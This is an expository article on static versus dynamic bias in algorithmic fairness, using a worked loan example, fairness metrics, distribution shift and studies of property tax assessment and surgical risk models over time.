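# Static and dynamic bias in AI fairness research

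## What bias means and how it is measured

Algorithmic bias is a systematic and unfair disparity in how a computer system treats different groups of people. Lenders, courts and employers use such systems to make or inform decisions. The field of algorithmic fairness studies how to detect and reduce this bias. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, the field took off after a dispute over COMPAS, a program that many US states and localities use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants.

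Most tests for bias happen once. A researcher takes a finished model, runs it on a fixed set of past cases and compares the results for, say, men and women. This measures static bias, since neither the model nor the population changes. In actual use, conditions usually change. Different people apply, engineers update the model, and the model's decisions can alter the lives of the people who apply next. Bias that changes during use for any of these reasons is dynamic bias. Concern about it predates modern machine learning. Friedman and Nissenbaum gave bias that emerges in use its own category in 1996. Abeba Birhane's entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that some critics consider a one-off, static fix through fairness metrics inadequate for structural problems. How well a single test predicts bias in later use depends first on what the test measures.

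### Two senses of the word

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define bias as deviation from a standard, so the same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. In the US employment figures they cite, women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both professions are statistically biased, because these figures are far from women's share of the population. Judging whether either is morally biased also requires a view about how jobs ought to be distributed and facts about how the numbers came about. Danks and London add that the engineering figure is perhaps more suspicious, because there is a history of workplace discrimination against women and no matching history against men.

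The two standards can conflict. Suppose a developer is building a system to allocate healthcare, and the current pattern of care is unjust. The developer might deliberately train the system on data that depart from the current facts, to make the allocation fairer. The result would be biased by the statistical standard because the developer was trying to meet the moral one.

Statisticians also use the word in a narrower technical sense, in which an estimate is biased if on average it misses the true value. The *Introduction* to the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), uses Amazon to illustrate this sense and to give a contrasting example. If Amazon's estimated delivery times were always a few hours too early, they would be statistically biased, but no social group would have a special complaint. However, a 2016 investigation of Amazon's free same-day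 delivery found that, in many US cities, the share of white residents whose neighbourhood had the service was more than double the share of Black residents. Amazon replied that it had designed the system around efficiency and cost, and that race was not an explicit factor. Barocas and colleagues still ask whether the disparity is justified and whether it is harmful, and they think the history of racial segregation bears on the second question. They say there would have been no similar outcry if the system had favoured ZIP codes ending in an odd digit.

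Philosophers disagree about whether "bias" has a neutral sense. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, describes two accounts. On the functional account, a bias is whatever lets a mind or machine settle on one conclusion when the evidence fits several. Human vision, for instance, relies on the assumption that light comes from above, which usually works very well. On Thomas Kelly's account, a bias is a systematic departure from a genuine norm, which makes it bad by definition. According to a review of his *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Kelly also allows an innocent sense for things like biased coins. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing that second sense.

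For measurement, a "disparity" or "gap" is a difference between groups that anyone can compute from the data, while "bias" is a systematic disparity that someone has judged to be unfair, a judgment that needs an argument. Statistics can still matter morally under this distinction. Stinson (2025) argues in *Fuck the Algorithm* that morally important bias can result from statistical bias.

### Training, testing and use

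Most of the systems in question are machine-learning models. To train a model, engineers collect past cases with known outcomes, such as old loan applications and whether each borrower repaid, and an algorithm searches them for patterns that predict the outcome, so nobody writes the decision rule by hand. The engineers then check the model's predictions on a test set, which is made up of cases they kept out of training. The model is deployed when it begins to inform decisions about new people. Engineers may later retrain it on newer data, which often includes records from the period of deployment.

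Fairness checks usually take place during testing. In the textbook's chapter *Classification*, Barocas and colleagues trained a standard model to predict income from US census data for California, Texas and Florida, then examined its scores on the test data. A given score corresponded to nearly the same chance of a high income in each of the three largest racial groups, and likewise for men and women. Snapshot evaluation means assuming that such a result also holds when the model is later used.

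This step assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the test data. A distribution here is a complete account of what kinds of people there are, in what proportions, and how often each kind has the outcome in question. *Classification* likens it to a table from which one can repeatedly draw rows at random "without change or deterioration". If loan applicants arrived like that, ten thousand test cases would be an excellent guide to the next ten thousand applicants, and the only error would come from random sampling.

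The chapter acknowledges that this is very different from a human population, which can change quickly. It also notes a related assumption, that the prediction does not influence the outcome. This assumption fails when a school predicts that a student will drop out and then helps the student stay. Measured bias can depend on place as well as time. Danks and London imagine a self-driving car trained only in Pittsburgh, which may show no statistical bias when measured against Pittsburgh traffic but does when measured against traffic across the United States, where its makers intend to sell it.

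### Three metrics and a bank

A fairness metric is a number that compares a model's decisions or errors across groups. There are dozens, but three are enough for most purposes, and a hypothetical example shows how they differ. A bank receives 100 loan applications from each of two groups. In group A, 60 applicants would repay, and the bank approves 48 of them and 6 applicants who would default. In group B, 30 applicants would repay, and the bank approves 24 of them and 6 who would default.

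| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 48 | 24 |
| Approved, would default | 6 | 6 |
| Refused, would repay | 12 | 6 |
| Refused, would default | 34 | 64 |
| Approval rate | 54% | 30% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 89% | 80% |

(A real bank could not fill in the two "refused" rows, because it never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid.)

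In the formulas below, Ŷ = 1 means the bank approves the applicant, Y = 1 means the applicant would repay, and G is the applicant's group. P(x | y) is the probability of x among the cases where y holds.

**Demographic parity** requires equal rates of approval:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

The bank fails, with approval rates of 54% and 30%. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections to this metric. First, a bank could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. Second, when the groups repay at different rates, even a bank with perfect foresight would violate it, because it would approve exactly the 60 people in group A and the 30 in group B who would repay.

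**Equal opportunity**, their own proposal, looks only at the people who would repay and asks that they have the same chance of a loan in each group. That chance is the true positive rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Here the bank passes, since 48 out of 60 and 24 out of 30 are both 80%. The metric doesn't constrain how the bank treats people who would default. A stricter version, equalised odds, also requires equal false positive rates, meaning that would-be defaulters in both groups must have the same chance of approval. The bank fails this version because it approves 6 of the 40 would-be defaulters in group A (15%) and 6 of the 70 in group B (about 9%).

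**Equal precision** starts from the decision and asks how often an approval turns out well:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

Of the bank's 54 loans to group A, 48 are good, or 89%. Of its 30 loans to group B, 24 are good, or 80%. An approval is therefore somewhat weaker evidence of repayment in group B, so the bank fails this test too.

One set of decisions has passed one test and failed two, and a little arithmetic shows why some such result was unavoidable. Call the share of a group that would repay its base rate. The share of applicants who receive a loan and repay it equals the base rate times the true positive rate. It also equals the approval rate times the precision. Hence:

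approval rate = base rate × true positive rate ÷ precision

For group A this gives 0.60 × 0.80 ÷ 0.89 = 0.54, and for group B 0.30 × 0.80 ÷ 0.80 = 0.30. If the groups have the same true positive rate and the same precision, their approval rates must have the same ratio as their base rates, here two to one. The bank can equalize any two of the three metrics across the groups. If it lent to only 3 defaulters in group B instead of 6, precision there would rise to 89% and match group A's, but the approval rate would drop to 27%. If it instead approved 54 people in group B and kept the true positive rate at 80%, it would have to lend to 30 people who default, and precision would fall to 44%.

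Researchers have proved more general results of this kind. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that when base rates differ between groups, an imperfect classifier with equal precision for each group cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that risk scores can meet two conditions at once only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. The first condition is that a given score means the same probability in every group, and the second is that people with the same outcome get the same average score in every group. Even meeting both conditions approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

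This largely explains the COMPAS dispute. ProPublica compared error rates, and the program's maker, Northpointe, answered that precision was equal. Both sides' figures were roughly right. In the records of 6,150 Broward County defendants that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants offended again. With that difference in base rates and equal precision, at least one error rate had to differ between the two groups.

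Real credit data show similar conflicts. In *Classification*, Barocas and colleagues used 2003 Federal Reserve statistics on the credit scores and payment records of 174,047 people, and assumed that a bad loan costs a lender six times what a good one earns. When they set approval thresholds purely for profit, Asian borrowers had twice the true positive rate of Black borrowers. When they required equal approval rates, Black borrowers had more than three times the false positive rate of Asian borrowers. In lending, a false positive is a loan that goes bad, which can hurt the borrower as well as the bank.

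### What a gap leaves open

The table is not enough to determine whether the invented bank is biased against group B, and a larger sample would not help. Hardt and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical scoring systems. The first combines an applicant's financial record with the applicant's group, or with a stand-in for the group such as the language spoken at home. The second uses only wealth, which in this scenario fully determines the chance of repayment and is unevenly spread between the groups. Hardt and colleagues chose the numbers so that the joint statistics of group, score and repayment are identical in the two cases. Any metric that uses only those three quantities must therefore give the same result for both, though the first system looks a lot like profiling and the second seems to pass along an existing inequality.

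What happens to people because of the score also matters. If a high COMPAS score leads to jail, extra false positives among Black defendants look plainly unfair to them. If it leads to a place in a helpful programme, the same error rates look different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry draws this contrast and describes a disagreement over what the metrics are for. Brian Hedden holds that one metric, which requires a score to mean the same probability in each group, is necessary for fairness. Deborah Hellman treats a difference in the balance of errors as only suggestive of unfairness, partly because that balance shifts with the base rate even when a decision-maker weighs the errors identically for everyone. Hellman's position seems safer for metrics in general, because no such metric can distinguish between the two scoring systems.

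Base rates also depend on how "would repay" is defined. In the Federal Reserve data, someone counts as a bad risk if, among other things, they fall 90 days behind on a single account. Even an accurate record can reflect earlier injustice. Living in a poor neighbourhood predicts failure to repay, so a poor applicant who would repay has trouble showing it. The encyclopedia entry cites the philosopher Grant's term for this problem, "evidentiary unfairness". The bank's equal true positive rates do not rule it out. Six people in group B would have repaid but were refused loans, and whether they have a complaint depends partly on why the bank could not tell them from the other 64 it refused.

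## What it means to call bias static or dynamic

In the 1990s Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum sorted the biases they had found in computer systems by origin. *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman, Brok and colleagues, 1996) summarises the categories. Preexisting bias is present in society before the system exists and enters the design through the people who make it, sometimes without their noticing. Technical bias comes from the design itself. The paper's example is a punch-card voting system whose long written directions made less educated voters more likely to spoil their ballots. Emergent bias appears only when real people use the finished system, usually some time later, after a change in "societal knowledge, user population, or cultural values".

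Their example of emergent bias is educational software. Many American programs put lessons inside games that reward competition and individual play. Pupils from cultures that avoid competition and encourage cooperation can be at a disadvantage with these games, even though the software has not changed.

This already contains much of the later worry about testing a system only once. A trial with the pupils the designers had in mind would probably have found nothing wrong. Friedman and colleagues also expected that some biases would be discovered only after release and that developers would have to address them in later versions.

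Emergent bias is still not quite the same as dynamic bias. If a school had had cooperative pupils from the first day, the disadvantage would have been emergent but constant. Conversely, a bias built into the design is dynamic if it grows or shrinks after release. The causes differ too. Friedman and Nissenbaum listed changes in the world around the software, and the programs in the workshop's examples did not learn from their users. *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (Dobbe, Dean and colleagues, 2018) reinterprets emergent bias as a matter of feedback, as when police records determine where patrols go and the patrols then produce more records. This goes beyond the original definition, since the pupils' play had no effect on the games.

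### Bias as a relation

The games put someone at a disadvantage only in combination with particular users. One can write this down by letting f stand for a model and P for the population it is applied to (a population here, not a probability). B(f, P) is then the gap between groups when f makes decisions about people from P. With equal opportunity as the metric:

B(f, P) = true positive rate in group A − true positive rate in group B

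For the invented bank, which approved 80% of the people who would repay in each group, B(f, P) is zero.

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, also separate the model from the population. They distinguish the source distribution, which supplies the data for building and testing a model, from the target distribution, which describes the people the model is intended for. They write that fairness is "not an inherent property of a model" and depends on what happens to people when a policy uses the model in a particular setting.

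Suppose the bank keeps its model for another year, and ten more people from group B apply, all of whom would repay. They are young and have short credit histories, and the model approves only two of them. It now approves 26 of the 40 people in group B who would repay, or 65%. If nothing has changed in group A, the gap has grown from zero to 15 percentage points even though the model is the same.

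Other changes in the population would not affect this gap. Suppose group B becomes more prosperous, so that 60 of its 100 applicants would repay instead of 30, while the model's inputs keep the same distribution among repayers and among defaulters. The true positive rate stays at 80%, but the approval rate rises from 30% to about 51%, which cuts the gap in approval rates from 24 points to about 3. Pfohl and colleagues call this pattern label shift when it occurs between groups, and the arithmetic is the same between years. Whether bias has changed can therefore depend on the metric, even when everyone agrees on how the population changed.

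Static bias is a single value, B(f, P), for a fixed model f and population P. Dynamic bias is an increase or decrease in B(f_t, P_t) during deployment, where f_t is the model in use at time t and P_t is the population at that time.

There are many ways to summarise such a series. *FairSense* (2025), which simulates systems over long periods, takes the average unfairness over all k states in a run and subtracts the unfairness of the first state:

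average increase = (F(s₁) + F(s₂) + … + F(s_k)) ÷ k − F(s₁)

A lender with gaps of 2, 4, 6 and 8 points in four successive quarters has an average gap of 5 and an average increase of 3 over the first quarter's gap. If neither the model nor the population changed, all four gaps would be equal and the increase would be zero, so one measurement would be enough. The formula ignores the order of later gaps. Gaps of 2, 8, 6 and 4 points also give an increase of 3, even though that lender's gap shrinks after the second quarter. Developers can add other criteria to FairSense, such as how often violations occur or how quickly the system reaches a biased state.

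### Fixed weights, fixed populations and single measurements

Researchers use "static" for at least three things, which can occur separately. One is a model whose weights, the numbers it learns in training, are fixed. The bank's model had fixed weights, but its bias changed because different people applied.

A population can also stay fixed while the model changes, as when engineers run every new version of a model on the same test set. This testing can show whether an update has widened a gap, but not how the applicants have changed.

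Finally, "static" can refer to measuring once. This describes the test rather than the system, since a tester can measure an unchanging system any number of times. In *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) built monitors that track a system's decisions as it runs and update an estimate of its fairness after every observation. They assume that the system is a Markov chain, in which the chance of the next event depends only on the current state. "Static" in their title therefore refers to the unchanging probabilities behind the system's decisions, not to a single measurement. More observations of such a system make the estimate more precise but can't reveal a change in those probabilities, because none occurs.

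Definitions often combine these meanings. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines static fairness as assuming that the environment and the system stay constant, and adds that such approaches usually assess effects at a single point in time. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) contrasts "static bias" with "dynamic feedback effects". The young applicants in the bank example do not clearly fit either category, since they came for reasons unrelated to feedback.

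### Where the change comes from

The population can change because of outside events, such as a recession, or because of the system's own decisions. Both change P_t, so a researcher can't distinguish them using only a record of B(f_t, P_t). If fewer people in group B can repay next year, a factory may have closed, or the bank's earlier refusals may have pushed people into more expensive debt. To find out which, the researcher has to estimate what would have happened without the bank's decisions. The answer affects the remedy because the bank controls its lending policy but not whether the factory stays open.

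The model can change too. Engineers may retrain it, or a manager may raise the score applicants need for approval. A language model, which produces text in reply to text, can change in more places. *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) describes layers that each shape what such a model writes: the texts it learned from, later tuning, the deployer's standing instructions (the "system prompt"), the application around it and the live conversation. A new system prompt can change the answers without changing the weights. Anyone measuring bias in use therefore has to define f as everything that turns a request into an answer or decision, not just the weights.

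The standard of fairness is a separate source of change. In decision systems, it comes from outside the system, such as from a law or a benchmark, and Murray-Rust and colleagues point out that people often leave it unstated. They cite a review by Ghosh and Wilson in which 82% of 189 papers on bias in AI and language models gave no working definition of "bias". Values of B(f_t, P_t) can be compared over time only if the metric stays the same.

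### Dynamic, sequential, temporal, long-term

Gohar and colleagues found that researchers often use "temporal", "sequential", "non-static" and "dynamic" fairness interchangeably, although the terms cover different settings. They adopt "long-term fairness" as the umbrella term. The earliest work in this area studied pipelines, such as a hiring process in which one stage shortlists candidates and the next makes the offers. Such a pipeline may be unfair overall even if each stage is fair, but this can happen within a short time and without any change in the group of applicants.

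The survey identifies four main settings in later work: dynamic modelling, distribution shift, delayed impact and performative prediction. Dynamic modelling covers systems that interact with a changing environment, often over many rounds.

| Term | What it describes | What changes the population |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential fairness | Several decisions, one after another | Possibly nothing |
| Distribution shift | People in use differ from people in the training data | Any cause |
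| Delayed impact | Effects on people that appear only after a lag | The decisions |
| Performative prediction | Data that change because a model is in use | Deployment of the model |

Even "long-term fairness" has a narrower and a broader sense. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) it means fair decision-making when decisions reshape the population they act on. Gohar and colleagues also include changes that the decisions do not cause, such as a pool of loan applicants changing with the economy. In eight of the 13 entries in their comparison of methods for long-term fairness, decisions do not affect how the environment develops. A method designed for such a setting may be little help to a lender whose refusals damage people's credit.

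"Temporal fairness" has another meaning in social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) uses the term to mean balancing interests over a sequence of decisions. Its example is a university that an AI system repeatedly fails to list for prospective students, even though it offers suitable programmes. The complaint is about the repetition, and would apply even if neither the system nor the students had changed.

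It therefore helps to reserve "dynamic bias" for a gap that changes and "long-term fairness" for a judgement about a whole period. The unlisted university may have a complaint about the whole period even if the gap never changed.

### The premises behind a single test

A bank that tests its model in January and lends with it until December is making an inference from B(f₀, P₀), the gap in the test, to fairness during the rest of the year. The inference goes through on four premises:

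1. The population stays the same, in that no outside event changes who applies or how likely they are to repay.
2. Deployment does not alter the population.
3. The model behaves in use as it did in the test.
4. Fairness at each moment amounts to fairness over time.

If neither outside events nor the bank's own lending changes the population, P_t equals P₀ all year. If the model also behaves as it did in the test, f_t equals f₀, so B(f_t, P_t) = B(f₀, P₀) at every moment. Because this equality covers each moment separately, the inference also needs the premise that connects the moments to the whole period.

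In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) catalogue the field's assumptions, many of which usually go unstated. They observe that evaluations of predictive models generally treat decisions as separate, symmetric and simultaneous. Treating them as separate means assuming that a decision about one person does not affect anyone else's outcome. But if a bank refuses someone a loan, a family member may find it harder to repay theirs. Treating decisions as symmetric means counting every mistaken refusal as equally harmful, whether the loan was for a degree or a holiday home. Treating them as simultaneous means evaluating them all in one batch, which leaves out any effect of earlier decisions on later ones. Mitchell and colleagues also cite Harcourt's argument that prediction-based decisions can backfire if people change their behaviour in response.

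The premise about the model's behaviour can be false even if nobody updates the model. Developers often test language models on multiple-choice questions, while users of the finished product get free text. *Developing A Framework to Support Human Evaluation of Bias* (2025) treats it as known that a model's behaviour in an application may not correspond well to its behaviour on benchmarks.

*Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) illustrates fairness over time with two people who share donuts. A rule based only on the current round can seem fair in each round and still leave Alice with far more donuts than Bob after many rounds. A record of past allocations would reveal the imbalance, but using it requires deciding how much weight to give the past.

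The four premises are sufficient for the inference, but not all are necessary. When group B became more prosperous, the population changed and equal opportunity still held. Changes can also cancel out, or reduce a gap. So if a premise is false, the January test no longer justifies saying that the system is fair in December, but the system has not necessarily become biased.

The test data must also represent the population on the day the tool goes into use. Mitchell and colleagues describe how this requirement fails for tools that predict whether a defendant will be rearrested before trial. The data usually come only from defendants whom judges released, because those kept in jail could not be rearrested. A gap measured on released defendants could therefore be wrong for defendants as a whole even if nothing changes over time.

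### What the static concept does well

The static concept is worth keeping even though the inference requires so much, partly because a record of dynamic bias consists of static measurements. Each value of B(f_t, P_t) is the gap for one model and one population.

Holding the population fixed is also the best way to compare models. If a bank runs two candidate models on the same applicants and one has a 3-point gap and the other a 12-point gap, any difference beyond sampling error must come from the models. If the bank had tested one model in 2024 and the other in 2026, the difference might have come from the applicants. A single gap is harder to interpret because, as Pfohl and colleagues show, even the best possible predictor will generally perform unequally across groups whose circumstances differ. Comparing models on the same data avoids some of this difficulty, because the differences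 between groups are the same for both models.

A test before release can also prevent harm, because a developer who finds a gap can fix it before the model has refused anyone. Monitoring usually finds bias in decisions that have already affected people. Friedman and colleagues thought that preexisting and technical bias could almost always be found when a system is created or installed. According to *Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026), most research on algorithmic fairness takes place in this static setting, with methods that modify a decision-maker once before deployment. The paper's own method intervenes while the system is running, so it canprevent harm after release too, but it would be odd to release a model with a known gap and rely on later intervention to correct it.

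A static claim is also useful for assigning responsibility, because it is narrow enough for someone to be held to it. If a developer says that a model is fair for a specified population and a test on that population finds otherwise, it is fairly clear who has to answer for it. After a year of use, the lender may have changed the threshold, another company may have supplied new data, and the local economy may have declined, so the people affected could find it much harder to say whose fault a gap is.

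Even a perfect static measurement could not distinguish Hardt and colleagues' two scoring systems. Dobbe and colleagues conclude that telling such cases apart requires a causal or dynamic model.

### Hard cases

**An unchanged model in another health system.** *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* (Naderalvojoud, Curtin and colleagues, 2025) tests a model that predicts which surgery patients will still be receiving opioids months later. It applies the model, which was trained on Stanford patients, without changes to 397,150 patients of the Veterans Health Administration. Prolonged opioid use was more common among these veterans (34.3%) than at Stanford (14.7%). The study measured the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a patient with prolonged use than to one without, which would be 0.5 for random guessing. This probability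 was 0.74 at Stanford, with equal performance across groups, and 0.70 among the veterans. Within the veteran group, it was 0.68 for Hispanic patients and 0.70 for non-Hispanic patients. The gap was larger between patients who had earlier opioid prescriptions (0.63) and those who had none (0.68).

Some of this apparent change may come from better measurement. The second test covered about 48 times as many patients as the Stanford test, which had 8,301. The researchers counted a difference between groups only when the confidence intervals did not overlap, so they could easily have missed a gap of 0.02 in the smaller Stanford sample. When they retrained the model on veterans' records, the overall figure rose to 0.82, but a disparity between patients with and without earlier prescriptions remained, so the move can't explain all of it.

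In the notation, the study compares B(f, P) for two populations, so it measures static bias twice. The bias would be dynamic if a single deployment spread from Stanford to the veterans' hospitals, because P_t would then change during use. The distinction affects who is at fault, because responsibility depends on which population the developers said the model was for. In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, Danks and London use the term "transfer context bias" for bias that arises when someone uses a system outside its intended setting, such as a research hospital's system in a rural clinic with fewer resources. They concede that this is arguably the user's bias and not the algorithm's. If the developers had intended the system for rural clinics, the same failure would count as a fault in the training data.

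**An unchanged model under new norms.** Suppose a new law requires the bank to satisfy demographic parity instead of equal opportunity. The bank, with approval rates of 54% and 30%, goes from compliant to non-compliant without changing any of its decisions. Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition of emergent bias covers this case because cultural values have changed. The case does not count as dynamic bias if that is defined as a change in B(f_t, P_t) under a fixed metric. Separating the two is useful because the bank can test for the new requirement by applying the new metric to its old test results, whereas a change in the applicants would require new data.

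Real cases can involve more than one kind of change. Mitchell and colleagues report that recent updates to one pretrial risk tool stopped counting missed court dates against a defendant after a certain time, in the name of fairness. The old records were as accurate as before, but people had decided that it was wrong to hold them against someone indefinitely. The developers then altered the model, so f_t changed too. In medicine, *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* describes growing scrutiny of clinical models that use race as a predictor, prompted by mounting evidence that they may create or worsen health inequities. Critics of such a model may have adopted a stricter standard, learned more about its effects, or both.

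Many AI assistants now keep a user's name, background and past conversations. Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Third-Person Audits* that a cue the user gives once can therefore influence later answers. To illustrate the possible harm, they describe two people who ask for the same help with a salary negotiation. One gets assertive tactics and the other gets hedged suggestions. An audit of a single exchange would catch only the first appearance of a cue.

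Here the weights stay fixed and the user is the same person, yet the answers can change. A tester can count the memory as part of the model, so that f_t changes with every conversation, or as part of the input, so that P_t does. Either choice works if applied consistently, but a tester who leaves the memory out may wrongly conclude from the fixed weights that the bias is static. How much difference memory makes is an empirical question. Abeliuk and colleagues cite a finding by Neplenbroek and others that models struggle to infer users' social characteristics from the implicit cues in realistic conversation histories. If that holds generally, facts that users state outright may matter more than hints that build up over time.

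## Bias that changes because the world changes

The first premise behind a single test is that no outside event changes the population. If one does, the bank's January result may no longer hold, depending on what changes and which metric the bank chose.

### Three kinds of shift

Researchers sort distribution shifts by which part of the population's statistics moves. Let X stand for what the model sees about a person, such as income, and Y for the outcome it predicts, such as repayment. Within a group G:

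- Covariate shift: P(X | G) changes, and P(Y | X, G) stays the same.
- Label shift: P(Y | G) changes, and P(X | Y, G) stays the same.
- Concept shift: P(Y | X, G) changes, and P(X | G) stays the same.

In a covariate shift, incomes fall, but someone on a given income is as likely to repay as before. In a label shift, more people default, but the spread of incomes among defaulters and among repayers stays the same. In a concept shift, incomes stay the same but no longer predict repayment as they did, perhaps because well-paid jobs have become insecure.

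The wording for covariate and concept shift follows *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022), which also shows that deploying a model can cause concept shift. The wording for label shift follows *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022). Usage varies. *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024) counts any change in P(Y | X) as concept shift, which makes most label shifts concept shifts too.

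Suppose a lender approves 80% of high-income applicants and 20% of low-income applicants, whichever group they belong to. Half of each group has a high income, so both groups have an approval rate of 50%. Then group B's high-income share falls to 25%:

before: 0.50 × 80% + 0.50 × 20% = 50%

after: 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 20% = 35%

The groups' approval rates now differ by 15 points, although the lender still treats any two people with the same income alike. If group A's incomes had fallen by the same amount, both rates would be 35% and there would be no gap. *Fairness under Covariate Shift* (2023) calls a change in only one group "asymmetric covariate shift". The size of the gap also depends on the lender's rule. High-income applicants are 60 points more likely to get a loan than low-income applicants, so each point of difference between the groups' high-income shares adds 0.6 points to the gap.

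To compare the three kinds of shift, suppose also that 90% of high-income and 50% of low-income applicants would repay, and that within each income band, the lender predicts who will repay no better than chance. For each shift, group A stays the same and one thing changes in group B.

| Change in group B | Approval rate | True positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (same as group A) | 50.0% | 58.6% | 82.0% |
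| Covariate shift: high-income share falls from 50% to 25% | 35.0% | 42.5% | 72.9% |
| Label shift: share who would repay falls from 70% to 40% | 41.4% | 58.6% | 56.6% |
| Concept shift: share of high-income applicants who would repay falls from 90% to 60% | 50.0% | 52.7% | 58.0% |

The concept shift does not change the approval rate because the lender sees the same incomes as before. A bank that monitored only approvals would miss the shift, even though 42% of its loans to group B defaulted, compared with 18% in group A.

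The label shift leaves the true positive rate alone, as it did when the invented bank's group B became more prosperous. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove that a model which satisfies equal opportunity or equalised odds before a label shift within groups will satisfy it afterwards. Demographic parity has no such protection, because

approval rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

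and a new base rate therefore moves the approval rate of any model that is better than guessing. Asiaee and Aryan also prove that such a model can satisfy demographic parity both before and after the shift only if the groups' base rates change in one particular ratio. When the difference between the true and false positive rates is the same in both groups, the two base rates must change by the same number of points, which would be a coincidence in a real economy.

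The guarantee for equal opportunity depends on the assumption behind it. In a hospital, that assumption fails if the same illness starts to cause different symptoms, or if staff start to record the symptoms differently. Pfohl and colleagues call this kind of difference "presentation shift" when it occurs between groups.

A change in group size is less of a threat. If group B grows from a tenth of applicants to a third but is otherwise unchanged, every figure in the table stays the same, because each describes only one group. But training a model to be fair does not protect it against the other shifts. As *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift* (2020) points out, a method that ignores shift can satisfy a fairness definition on the training data and severely violate it on later data.

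### Frozen values in a moving market

Property tax in Cook County, Illinois, is an unusually clear case of a gap that changed while every output stayed the same. The county assessor assigns each home a value, which determines the owner's tax, and revises the values in one third of the county each year. Each home therefore keeps its assessment for three years, even if market prices change.

Liu (2026), in *Fairness Drift*, measured how the ratio of assessed value to sale price changes as homes get more expensive. In the southern suburbs in 2017, the slope was −0.46 on a logarithmic scale, so a home selling for twice as much as another had a ratio about 27% lower, and its owner paid tax at a lower effective rate. Between 2017 and 2022, prices nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. The slope moved to −0.38, a gap of about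 23%, before the county had reassessed any homes there. The houses were the same, but their features now implied different prices, a concept shift that made the tax fairer.

Meanwhile the county had adopted a machine-learning model. It removed about half of the over-assessment of cheaper homes relative to expensive ones when it reached Chicago in 2021, but had no detectable effect on this disparity when it reached the southern suburbs in 2023. According to Liu, market changes had already corrected part of the disparity in the suburbs, and the boom then stalled in the neighbourhoods where prices had been rising fastest, so the new assessments there were too high from the start. In Chicago, prices in such neighbourhoods kept rising, and the same model left homes there under-assessed. A study of only one of these places could easily have attributed the effects of changing house prices to the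 model.

### Eleven years of surgical records

Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, called this kind of change fairness drift, which they defined as performance drift that differs across subpopulations. They also showed that drift in overall performance is easy to misread. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, a model that flags suicide risk had to flag a median of 19 patients to find one true case. In February 2021 the figure jumped, and the median after that was 136, because the hospital had started applying the model to a much broader set of patients. Among the original kind of patient, the figure was still 22.

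Three years later, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) published *Emerging algorithmic bias*, a study long enough to track changes in fairness itself. They used the records of 1,739,666 surgical cases at US Department of Veterans Affairs facilities between 2013 and 2023. From the 2013 cases they built three models, without race or ethnicity as inputs, to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They measured each model's performance every quarter from 2014 to 2023, comparing Black with white patients and women with men. They left one version of each model unchanged and updated the other when its predicted risks drifted from the actual rates.

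The models ran on stored records, so their predictions cannot have influenced anyone's care. The study is therefore a fairly clean test of the premise that the population stays the same. If a frozen model's gaps changed, it was because of changes in the patients, their treatment or how hospitals recorded both.

The gaps on the 2013 test cases, in percentage points, were as follows. An asterisk means that the 95% confidence interval includes zero.

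| Gap in 2013 | Death | Readmission | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Black minus white | +2.0 | −0.5* | +1.3 |
| True positive rate, Black minus white | +5.4* | +2.0* | +3.4* |
| Accuracy, women minus men | +12.5 | +9.6 | +9.0 |
| True positive rate, women minus men | +8.6* | −13.8 | −17.9 |

Women started well ahead on accuracy but well behind on two of the true positive rates. These results are compatible because women had fewer complications, and a model can be accurate for a low-risk group by rarely predicting complications, while missing many of the people who do have them. The pneumonia figure is very uncertain, with an interval from about 1 to 34 points, because the test set contained few women.

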